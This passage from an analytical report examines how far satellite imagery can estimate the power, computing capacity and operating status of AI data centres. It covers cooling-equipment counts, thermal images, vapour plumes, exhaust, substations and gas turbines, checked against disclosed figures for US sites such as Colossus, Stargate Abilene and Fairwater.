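The combined range is a factor of 2.3 either side of 60,000, or roughly 26,000 to 140,000 H100e. This calculation is rough because nobody knows how likely each type of chip is, but it shows that one reliable leak about the hardware would help more than any number of sharper images. Measuring the site's power perfectly would narrow the range only to 27,000–130,000, while learning that the chips were B200s would narrow the range and raise it, to about 93,000–183,000.

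This problem does not go away when the owner is known. All the buildings in Epoch AI's estimates for Google Omaha have 79 MW of IT power, but the newer ones have better chips:

| Building | Start of operation | Computing capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

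If the projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first while using no more power. An analyst who did not know when Google had installed or replaced the chips could therefore misjudge computing capacity by a large factor, even with a perfect estimate of the power. Estimates for existing buildings can change too. An earlier version in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* listed the first two buildings at 108,000 H100e, compared with 88,000 now, although the estimate of their power stayed at 158 MW.

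### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to determine the type of chip, the number of chips or the power consumption from an image. Epoch AI's method addresses part of this problem.

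The cooling method works best for estimating power capacity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for SpaceXAI's first Colossus site, a wide range that includes the published expected capacity of 300 MW. Heim and Pilz are right, though, if they mean the power a site is actually using. Operators install enough cooling for hot days and full load, so a half-idle cluster may have the same equipment outside as a busy one. An analyst can count a tower's fans in an ordinary image but cannot tell how fast they are turning.

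The number of chips can be estimated roughly without knowing their type. The 100 MW site could hold about 57,000 B200s or 56,000 Ascend 950DTs. *Power, Cooling & Energy* puts the IT load of 1,000 H100s at about 1.3 MW, so the site could hold about 77,000 of those. Mistaking one of these three chips for another would change the count by less than 40%. A chip that used much less power would widen the range, and empty racks would lower the count.

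Heim and Pilz's objection about chip type stands. The Federation concedes that images cannot show the hardware indoors, but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's method takes the chip type from sales estimates and company disclosures, which are likely to be poorest for the sites that a rival government most wants to hide. For such a site, an analyst would do better to report the IT power and a separate computing estimate for each plausible chip, because a single H100e figure would obscure the largest source of uncertainty.

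## Testing remote estimates against US sites of known size

Several companies have disclosed the power or the number of chips at their American AI data centers, so analysts can check estimates made from images against those figures. The estimates have mostly been close when analysts identified the cooling equipment correctly, and the worst known error came from mistaking one kind of cooling for another. But the checks are less independent than they seem.

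### Epoch AI's accuracy figures

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model's estimates with a site's true cooling capacity in two cases, and it describes both estimates as near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI bases its claim to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time on a further analysis.

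There are only two matches, and one appears to be the Google building in Omaha, where the permit figure covers two buildings, so the match may be off by a factor of two. The comparisons behind the 77–118% range are not clean out-of-sample tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its largest error was initially higher and that it then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model tuned to certain sites will usually fit them better than new ones.

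The factor of 1.4 makes some allowance for this, since the 77–118% range corresponds to a factor of only 1.3. If the errors followed a bell curve on a ratio scale, 80% within a factor of 1.4 would mean 95% within a factor of about 1.7. But there has been an error of a factor of four, which would almost never happen with that distribution.

### Mistaking dry coolers for cooling towers at Fairwater

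Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now estimates the IT power of the site's first building at 369 MW. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 1.5 GW, about four times as much, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The mistake was easy to make. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*, the cooling system has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. They are slightly wider than the 5.5 m fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, so an analyst could not have told the two systems apart by fan size. A total of 1.5 GW works out to 8.7 MW per fan, while 369 MW works out to 2.1 MW.

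Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* describes a closed liquid loop, filled during construction, that cools more than 90% of the facility. A sealed loop loses no water to the air, so most of the site cannot be using ordinary cooling towers.

For this site, Epoch AI relies on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data. It does not list the cooling model among its evidence, so we cannot conclude from the corrected figure that the model works on dry coolers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 369 MW of IT power means 443 MW of facility power. This is close to the figure from Glenn Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large computing sites and identifies Fairwater from photographs as a 450 MW Microsoft project. Both figures may come from the same public documents, though.

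### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI has six sources for its power capacity, some direct reports and others calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. If 147 MW is correct, an analyst who had only the source with the highest figure would have overestimated each building's capacity by 29%.

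A later disclosure is consistent with the choice but hardly tests the cooling model. On 10 September 2026, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the same IT power per building, but Epoch AI probably took its figure from the developer, Crusoe, which had already reported it. It is still reassuring that Oracle's and Crusoe's numbers agree.

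It was harder to tell how much of the site was running. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, which is what four buildings at 147 MW would need. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in March. But on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits the IT power of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the other two started operating around 23 May. The April figure was therefore about twice the true one, although the estimate for each building was probably sound.

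Fairwater had an even longer gap between looking finished and running. The cooling equipment and generators at its first building looked complete on 26 September 2025, but the building did not become operational until 16 April 2026, nearly seven months later, according to a Microsoft post cited by Epoch AI. At a fast-growing site, a delay that long can matter more than any error in counting chillers.

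### Colossus 1 and Amazon's standard buildings

The estimated range for Colossus 1, roughly 200 to 500 MW, includes the published 300 MW, but it is so wide that this agreement proves little. The geometric mean of its two ends is 316 MW, and each end differs from that by a factor of 1.6.

The reference value is also ambiguous. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of the site's computing capacity, it gave the size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes that this means IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power would then be about 420 MW. If 300 MW is the facility power, the IT power is about 214 MW. The range includes all of these figures, so only a large error would have caused the method to fail this test.

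Epoch AI now gives a single estimate of 340 MW of IT power, at most 13% above Anthropic's figure. The estimate seems to come mainly from counting chips, because it rises by 139 MW for every 100,000 H100s or H200s. The comparison is therefore a weak check on the cooling model, though it suggests that the method of converting chips into power is about right.

Colossus 1 also shows how a single image can mislead. In September 2025 the owner was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and both were on the site. By 11 February 2026 the towers were doing all the cooling. A count of all the equipment in the September image would have included some old units along with their replacements. Epoch AI instead lowered its estimate to 268 MW during the changeover and restored it to 340 MW in November.

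Epoch AI excludes Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, from its cooling model, so the range of 77–118% describes only buildings to which the model applies. American analysts can often use air-quality permits instead, which give the number and power of the backup generators. From images alone, they could count the generators but would have to guess the power of each one.

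### The dispute over Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI used a satellite image to estimate the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

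Figures that SpaceX later disclosed make it possible to check this argument. Epoch AI quotes the company's stock-market filing as giving "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for the first 110,000 processors, and interprets this as the power of the GPU servers. Other IT equipment adds 14%:

Power per GPU = 210 MW ÷ 110,000 × 1.14 ≈ 2.18 kW

IT power for 550,000 GPUs = 550,000 × 2.18 kW ≈ 1,200 MW

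IT power the cooling could support = 350 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 320 MW

The visible cooling could support roughly 146,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the number claimed. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity was at most twice the estimate, which would still have supported only about 290,000. Even a rough estimate therefore showed that the site could not run all the claimed GPUs at full power.

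SpaceX's filings also support Epoch AI's side of the dispute. They list 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s, at least 220,000 more planned GB300s and about 100,000 older H100s, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI dates the first GB300 cluster to April, which leaves 239 MW of IT power in January. Adding all of Colossus 1 brings the total to about 580 MW of IT power, or 810 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. Musk may have been counting chips the company had not yet installed.

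Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW by May. It later estimated the site's IT power at 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. At a PUE of 1.4, those are about 690 MW and 1,320 MW of facility power, so the site's facility power probably passed 1 GW between the two dates. The forecast therefore looks good, although the later estimates are also Epoch AI's.

The filing allows two more direct checks of the cooling method. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* calculated that the 119 chillers it counted in August 2025 could support about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 in September and put their cooling capacity at 200 MW. This isn't directly comparable with the company's 210 MW, which is server power. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the chillers could support 182 MW of IT power, 24% less than the 239 MW that Epoch AI derives from the filing. That error is just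 outside the published range. Builders may have added more cooling before the cluster started in October, which would narrow the gap.

The June check came out better. Epoch AI estimated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the on-site generation about 900 MW. The filing implied 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power, so the cooling estimate was 10% too low and the generation estimate 5% too low. The two estimates were based on different equipment, so they were unlikely to share a mistake. However, Epoch AI knew the company's figure when it published the estimates, and that figure was partly a plan, because the filing described this capacity as the next phase of expansion.

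### What carries over to China

A megawatt of computing produces a megawatt of heat in Inner Mongolia just as it does in Tennessee. The relationship between a chiller's fans and its capacity should also hold approximately if Chinese sites use equipment similar to the products in Epoch AI's sample. Capacity depends on climate as well, because an air-cooled unit can remove more heat when the outside air is colder.

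Much of the other evidence does not carry over. The table shows the evidence Epoch AI lists for its timelines of power and computing capacity. It omits satellite images, which Epoch AI uses for every site, and general data on chips. The entries for Ulanqab, a Chinese site run by the company VNET, come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

| Site | Cooling model | Company disclosures | Regulatory filings | Drone images |
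|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Colossus 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Colossus 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | no | yes | yes | no |
| Huawei Horinger | yes | yes | no | no |
| VNET Ulanqab | yes | no | no | no |

All four American sites have company disclosures, and three have regulatory filings. Neither Chinese site has filings, and the power estimate for Ulanqab depends on images and the cooling model. This gap is serious because documents and company statements can reveal or prevent mistakes. Oracle's post showed that half of the apparently finished buildings at Abilene were not yet running, and Microsoft's description of its sealed loop could have prevented the error at Fairwater. Similar mistakes in China could go uncorrected for years.

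Familiarity with building designs is also less help in China. Amazon repeats its designs, which let Epoch AI match a building in Mississippi to one in Indiana, but an unfamiliar Chinese design may have no known counterpart. The Federation of American Scientists, which drew its guidelines for recognising equipment mainly from American sites, warns that fans and chillers may look different across companies and countries. Analysts can learn to recognise a Chinese company's standard building, but unless someone discloses the size of at least one, they may misjudge every copy in the same way.

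For a site known only from images, a margin of error of a factor of two either way would be more prudent than 1.4. This matches the uncertainty in manufacturers' specifications, but it is a judgement, because the margin for China cannot be measured from the American comparisons. An estimate of 200 MW would then mean 100–400 MW instead of about 140–280 MW, which is still precise enough to distinguish the site from a gigawatt cluster if the analyst has identified the type of cooling correctly.

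### A blind test with permits withheld

Researchers could measure how much accuracy analysts lose on Chinese sites by giving them equally little information about American ones. A referee would choose sites with disclosed IT power, preferably ones that opened after the last adjustment to the cooling model. The analysts would receive satellite images but no names, addresses, permits, news reports or aerial photographs. For each site they would record the type of cooling, an estimate of IT power and an 80% range. The referee would then hand over the permits and company documents, ask for a second estimate, and finally reveal the true figures.

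The difference in accuracy between the two rounds would show how much the documents contribute. Analysts might recognise famous sites such as Abilene, so the test would need less familiar ones or analysts new to the field. It should include standard Amazon buildings, and its results should include cases where analysts produced no estimate. To measure the effect of unfamiliar designs, the referee could fit the model without one owner's buildings and then test it on them.

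*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* has capacity data for 403 possible test sites. The referee would have to select carefully, because some of the capacities are inferred rather than reported and the sites average only 39.9 MW of facility power. They also average about 1,600 watts of facility power per square metre of floor, so a simple rival method is to multiply floor area by that figure and ignore the cooling. For Fairwater, which has 1.2 million square feet of floor space according to Lockwood, this gives about 180 MW instead of 450 MW. A cooling model should do better than that, at least at AI sites.

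The test would need a fair number of sites. If 80% of the true values really fall within the stated ranges, the standard error of the measured share is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ number of sites)

For a method that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 13 percentage points with 10 sites, 7 with 30 and 4 with 100. Ten sites would be enough to identify a method that was usually wrong, but not to reliably distinguish one that was right 80% of the time from one that was right 65% of the time.

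SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* compares satellite observations with reported opening dates for 168 projects totaling 11 GW, so it tests timing rather than size. SynMax was testing its own forecasts, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the large sample suggests that a test of size on a similar scale would be practical.

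## Heat, exhaust and other signs that a site is running

A data center can look finished for months before it does much computing. The owner still has to install and test the servers, and the chips or the grid connection may arrive late. Fairwater's first building started operating nearly seven months after it looked complete, whereas Epoch AI allows only three months to fit out one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger. To tell whether a site is running, an analyst needs signs of activity such as heat, turning fans, water vapour or exhaust gas.

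### How satellites measure temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal infrared sensor measures radiance, the power that each patch of ground radiates towards the satellite per unit of area and angle. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes software that turns radiance into temperature for Landsat, a series of American satellites whose images are free. An intermediate step is the brightness temperature, at which a perfect emitter would produce the measured radiance:

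Brightness temperature = K₂ ÷ ln(K₁ ÷ radiance + 1)

K₁ and K₂ are constants for each sensor. Calculating the surface temperature also requires the emissivity, which is the share of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off. If an analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 for a roof whose true value is 0.90, the roof will seem up to 4°C cooler than it is.

The air between the roof and the satellite also absorbs some of the radiation. For a temperature map of Cambridge, England, *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) took emissivity from a dataset with 100 m resolution and water vapour from one with 278 km cells. The emissivity data would be too coarse to separate most roofs from their surroundings, and the water-vapour data would miss the damp air above a cooling tower.

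Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 m wide, and each satellite returns to a site every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates heat in cities. Users often download the thermal images with 30 m pixels, but these are interpolated and add no detail. The 14 fans on one of Google's buildings in Omaha have a combined area of about 330 square metres, or 3% of one Landsat pixel. If the fans were 15°C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's average temperature by only about 0.5°C.

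The British company SatVu offers much sharper images than Landsat's. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m, fine enough to separate a row of cooling towers from the hall beside it. About 800 of its pixels fit into one of Landsat's. Each scene covers 4.5 by 3.5 km, according to *SatVu*, a page on UP42, an online marketplace for satellite data.

### Why roof temperature says little about megawatts

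The planned data center at Ajman has 100 MW of capacity and a footprint of 100,000 square metres, so it would produce 1,000 watts of heat per square metre. Suppose that a surface in a light wind loses about 20 watts per square metre for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings. If all the heat left through the roof:

Roof warming = 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50°C

A roof that hot would be obvious from space. But roofs have insulation, and a typical one might let through 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. With the hall 20°C warmer than the air outside:

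Heat through the roof = 0.3 × 20 = 6 watts per square metre

Roof warming = 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3°C

Only 0.6 MW of the 100 MW would leave this way. The amount would barely change with the computing load, because operators try to keep the hall at a steady temperature.

The cooling equipment is a better target, but it also radiates very little of the heat it removes. At ordinary temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The 14 fans in Omaha, at 15°C above their surroundings, would therefore radiate about 30 extra kilowatts. The towers' cooling capacity is thousands of times larger. Epoch AI estimates it at 210.5 MW, while the draft permit suggests about half that. Nearly all the heat leaves in moving air and water vapour, but satellites that map land temperature measure surfaces rather than air. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly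 Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses this distinction in its criticism of urban heat maps.

Even the temperature of the exhaust air would not give the load by itself:

Heat removed = airflow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

An air-cooled unit that removes half as much heat with half the airflow warms the air by as many degrees as a unit at full load. A sharp thermal image could show which units are warm, and so roughly what share of the cooling is running, but an analyst would also need to know the airflow to estimate how much heat the units are removing.

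Sunlight can easily hide these small differences. Under strong sun of 1,000 watts per square metre, a dark roof that absorbs 90% of the light takes in 700 watts per square metre more than a white one that absorbs 20%. By the same rule of thumb, the dark roof would be 35°C warmer, even if both buildings were empty. In the *HeatMat* simulation of a Detroit district, the darkest concrete roofs were also the hottest, and the simulated temperature pattern resembled a Landsat image taken at the same time.

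Night images avoid most of the interference from sunlight, although roofs and paving release stored heat for hours after sunset. HotSat uses a narrower band of wavelengths by day than by night, presumably to exclude some reflected sunlight. Wind weakens the signal at any hour by cooling surfaces. The safest comparison is between similar buildings in the same image, or between night images of one building in similar weather before and after its expected opening.

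### Independent tests and SatVu's claims

The best precedent comes from nuclear monitoring. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) showed that the Landsat-5 satellite could detect the warm roofs of large gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium and use enormous amounts of electricity. *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examined archived Landsat-5 images of one such plant in Ohio. This work supports the idea of using roof heat to tell whether a site is running, but a modern data hall with good insulation and liquid cooling should have a much cooler roof than these plants.

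The largest study of data centers themselves found warming that waste heat probably cannot explain. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) combined NASA temperature data at 500 m resolution with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. It found that the ground was about 2°C warmer when the data centers began operating than it had been on average over the previous five years, with 1°C of warming as far as 4.5 km away.

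Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, objects that most of these sites draw only about 10–20 MW and power up gradually, and that their concrete roofs and car parks could account for the warming. A rough calculation supports him on waste heat, since warming a circle with a radius of 4.5 km by 1°C would take nearly 1,300 MW, assuming 20 watts per square metre for each degree. Roofs and car parks are a less convincing explanation at that distance, because those of one site cover only a tiny part of the circle. Roofs also go on months before the servers start. Wider development or a flaw in the analysis seems more likely. Comparing data centers with other new buildings would have helped to settle the matter, but Marinoni and colleagues did not do this.

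SatVu makes much stronger claims for its sharper images. Its article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that heat can reveal when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before it is announced, and whether its activity matches the claimed capacity. The article doesn't compare heat readings with metered power or known opening dates. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is wrong because cloud blocks the infrared radiation the sensor detects. UP42 supplies a cloud mask with the images and warns that cloud may cover up to 100% of a high-priority order.

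SatVu's showcase image is weak evidence too. In December 2025, the company released a thermal picture of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed near-real-time activity (SatVu, 2025). But the picture came from HotSat-1, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and that satellite had stopped working in December 2023, so the picture was about two years old or more. It may well show which equipment was warm when it was taken, but a single picture cannot show how warmth varies with load.

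Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that SatVu released several newer HotSat-2 images in May 2026. According to the company, one showed reduced operations at India's Jamnagar refinery. A refinery's furnaces and flares are far hotter than anything at a grid-powered data center, so success there would not carry over directly.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because their heat is hard to mask. Although data centers can't easily avoid producing heat, very little of it reaches a satellite as radiation, so the method looks more promising for checking a known site than for finding a hidden one. No one seems to have independently tested 3.5 m infrared images against AI data centers of known load.

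Thermal cameras closer to the ground avoid the resolution problem. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine when American data centers are operating, but analysts can't fly a drone over a rival's data center.

### Turning fans, vapour and parked cars

Ordinary optical images can reveal that a fan is turning. Many satellites have separate rows of detectors for red, green and blue light, and each row passes over the same spot at a slightly different moment. Software lines up the three images so that stationary objects match. A moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour, which leaves coloured fringes around the fan. Epoch AI calls these "colored motion artifacts" and has used them as a sign of operation at Huawei's Horinger site.

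As an illustration, suppose that a fan 5.5 m across makes two turns a second and that the red and blue detectors pass over it a tenth of a second apart:

Movement of blade tip = π × 5.5 m × 2 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5 m

The sharpest commercial satellites record colour in pixels about 1.2 m wide, and the colour image is sharpened using a finer black-and-white one. The blade tip would therefore move about three colour pixels, enough to leave a visible fringe. The method should work much better for cooling towers and large dry coolers than for air-cooled chillers, whose fans are often less than one colour pixel across.

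The fringes are not a reliable measure of a fan's speed, because its blades look alike. If a fan has eight blades, a turn of 45° puts each one where its neighbour was, and the fan looks still. Other patterns can each result from several different speeds. A turning fan also does not prove that servers are running, since engineers test the cooling before a site opens and wind can turn an idle fan.

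Vapor is stronger evidence than airflow alone because it also requires heat. Warm, damp air from a cooling tower forms a visible plume when it meets colder air. Zhang and von Hippel used declassified images from American spy satellites to show that a resolution of 1 m would reveal plumes from large operating towers. Those towers were much bigger than the ones at data centers, but today's images are about three times sharper.

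A missing plume is weak evidence that a site is idle when the weather is warm and dry, and air-cooled chillers never produce one. Weather is unlikely to explain why one building has a plume and an identical neighbour in the same image has none. A plume that recurs over several months is better evidence that a data center is running than one seen only once, because engineers can test the cooling with electric heaters before the servers arrive. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, used steam that appeared periodically from January 2026 to infer that a nuclear reprocessing plant in China's Gansu province had probably started operating.

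Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. Full car parks can also mislead, because construction needs many more people than operation. A drop from thousands of vehicles to a few hundred may be a better sign that a site has opened than a full car park.

### Exhaust from generators and turbines

Gas turbines and diesel generators produce nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because the gas absorbs blue and violet sunlight. It usually breaks down within hours, so high concentrations stay fairly close to their source. But each pixel is several kilometres wide, so it combines a data center's exhaust with that of nearby roads, factories and power stations.

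At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee looked for the effect of SpaceXAI's Memphis turbines by comparing satellite measurements of South Memphis before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3%, and peak levels immediately around the data center had risen by 79%. Weather or traffic could have changed the average that much. The rise in peak levels is more striking, but a few still days can raise them. A convincing test would compare the area with similar districts that had no new turbines.

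The method should work better for larger plants with fewer neighbours. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that the company's turbines across the border in Mississippi produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. Many of them lack the pollution controls that would make the plume fainter. A cluster that takes all its power from the grid would produce such a plume only when its backup generators ran.

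Thermal images are more direct, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings. A surface at 350°C is roughly 300 times as bright as one at 20°C at HotSat's wavelengths of about 4.5 micrometres, but only 12 times as bright at Landsat's, which are about 11 micrometres. A hot stack can therefore stand out in a HotSat image even if it fills only a small part of a pixel.

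The clearest published example is a flyover of Colossus 1 commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group. It found that 33 of 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The center's release, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, gives the capacity of all 35 as 422 MW. If the turbines were of similar size, the 33 hot ones could generate about 400 MW. The images are good evidence that these turbines were running, but turbines stay hot at partial load, so their actual output could have been much lower.

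### Radar

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records their echoes, so it can follow construction even where cloud hides a site for weeks. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* notes that commercial constellations now offer radar images at regular intervals. New walls, steel frames and rows of equipment change the echoes, so an analyst can see roughly when each appeared.

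Radar is less useful once construction ends because it does not measure heat. It might still detect some activity, because software can compare two images and identify surfaces that have moved by a fraction of the radar's wavelength, which is usually a few centimetres. In principle, a fan that turned between two passes would look different from one that stayed still. The Federation of American Scientists leaves radar to future research, and nobody appears to have tested this idea on data centers.

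### Comparing the signs

The table rates each sign by how well it could show construction, operation and load at a known site. The ratings are judgements, because few of the methods have been properly tested on AI data centers.

| Sign | Construction | Operation | Load level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment in optical images | strong | weak | none |
| Coloured fringes on fans | none | good for large fans | rough, from the share turning |
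| Vapour plumes | none | good when present | rough, from the share of towers with plumes |
| Parked cars | some | weak | none |
| Thermal images at 100 m | weak | weak, except for very large heat sources | none |
| Thermal images at 3.5 m | some | promising but untested | rough, from the share of warm units |
| Thermal images of turbines | none | strong for the turbines | weak |
| Nitrogen dioxide | none | weak near other sources | weak |
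| Radar | good | untested | none |

Load is the hardest to judge because most of these signs show a single moment and many also depend on the weather. On a cold morning, a site may need only a few fans even when every server is busy. An analyst could learn more by recording the share of fans spinning on many different dates and comparing days with similar temperatures. A lasting rise from two towers in seven to six in seven would suggest that the load had grown substantially, though it wouldn't show by how many megawatts.

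## Substations, power lines and dedicated power plants

An analyst can also put an upper limit on a site's load by estimating the capacity of its grid connection and its own generators, since the site can't run for long on more power than they can provide together. The actual load may be far lower.

### Reading a grid connection

The power that a line can carry depends on its voltage and current:

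Power ≈ √3 × voltage × current

At 1,000 amperes, a 110 kV line carries about 190 MW, a 161 kV line 280 MW and a 220 kV line 380 MW. An analyst can often judge the voltage from images, because higher voltages need taller towers and more space between the wires. The maximum current is harder to judge, since it depends on the thickness of the wires and how hot they can safely get.

At the substation, each transformer has a rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are nearly the same as megawatts. Outdoor transformers are large enough to count in a sharp image, and their size gives a rough idea of their rating. Operators often keep one in reserve so that a failure doesn't stop the site:

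Firm capacity = (number of transformers − 1) × rating of each

Three 100 MVA transformers would then support about 200 MW, or 300 MW if the operator took the risk of running without a spare.

Parts that are barely visible from above can limit a site's power to less than the visible equipment suggests. The first Colossus data center occupies a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and first used the factory's substation. According to *xAi Project Quick Facts*, published by the city's utility, MLGW, a few extra circuit breakers would raise that substation's capacity to 50 MW. The utility also required $1.7 million of improvements to a 161 kV line before the site could take 150 MW. By the formula above, 150 MW needs only about 540 amperes at that voltage, so an analyst could easily have judged the old line sufficient.

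Reusing a factory also leaves less new grid construction to see. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's planned data center at Lordstown, Ohio, to draw its power from the grid because the Foxconn plant there already has a substation.

The owner of a new substation may have sized it for buildings that are still empty. At Stargate Abilene, the substation looked complete in March 2026, when Epoch AI could not yet confirm that four of the eight buildings were operating. Even a full site may sometimes use less power than its connection allows. Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies Memphis with power, made SpaceXAI commit to cutting its load at 30 minutes' notice.

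### The Colossus 1 substations

The Federation of American Scientists estimated the capacity of one of Colossus 1's three substations by comparing its size with another's. In July 2024, MLGW labelled a satellite image of the site, giving 8 MW for the old substation to the northeast and 150 MW for a planned one to the northwest. A third substation later appeared to the southeast. It was about the same size as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

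The utility's figures seem to confirm this. MLGW (2025) said in May that the site was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the first new one, and that a second new substation, then under construction, would supply another 150 MW. The Federation calls its inference broadly accurate and treats the gap between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images can't give exact figures.

The simpler explanation for that gap is that SpaceXAI had asked for power in two blocks of 150 MW, and the old substation's 8 MW left 142 MW of the first block. These are the amounts the utility agreed to supply, and the transformers may be able to handle more. The test was also easy, because MLGW had published the size of the second block months before the October 2025 image that the Federation analysed. The case supports the assumption that two similar substations built for the same customer at the same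 site have similar capacity, but it doesn't show that an analyst could estimate the capacity of either without a published figure for the other.

The third substation's appearance was also a poor guide to when it would supply power. It looked complete on 17 September 2025, though it was not yet connected to the building. Epoch AI assumed it began operating in November, because the utility had expected it to start that autumn. But TVA's board did not authorise the extra 150 MW of firm power until February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Firm power is supply that the utility guarantees, so the site may have received some interruptible power earlier. An analyst who counted the substation as soon as it looked finished could still have been almost five months early.

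More seriously, the grid connection did not cap this site's power use. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, or about 390 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. The grid supplied at most 150 MW, so about 240 MW had to come from elsewhere if the site ran at full load. The case is even clearer for Colossus 2, because in July 2025 MLGW was supplying about 0.5 MW to its address for general services and nothing to the supercomputer (MLGW, 2025). The rest of the power at both sites came from gas.

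### Counting gas turbines

A gas turbine is larger than a backup diesel generator and has a cylindrical exhaust stack, which looks like a circle from above. At Colossus 1, the Federation identified square grey air filters beside the stacks, as well as features shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines stood in rows, all facing the same way.

An analyst needs to know the turbine models to convert a turbine count into megawatts. In August 2024, *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the county health department, listed four turbines of 16 MW each and at least 14 with a reported capacity of 2.5 MW each. Together they could generate about 100 MW. An analyst who counted 18 turbines without distinguishing the models might have estimated from 45 to 288 MW.

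The Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 turbines in aerial photographs in April 2025. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, when the county approved 15. The Federation compares the 35 turbines with the permit for 15 and concludes that the company was in clear violation of it, but that permit did not exist in April. The image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, within the limit.

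Images also helped check how many turbines were running. Days after the April photographs, the mayor of Memphis claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center then commissioned the thermal flyover, which showed that 33 of the 35 were hot.

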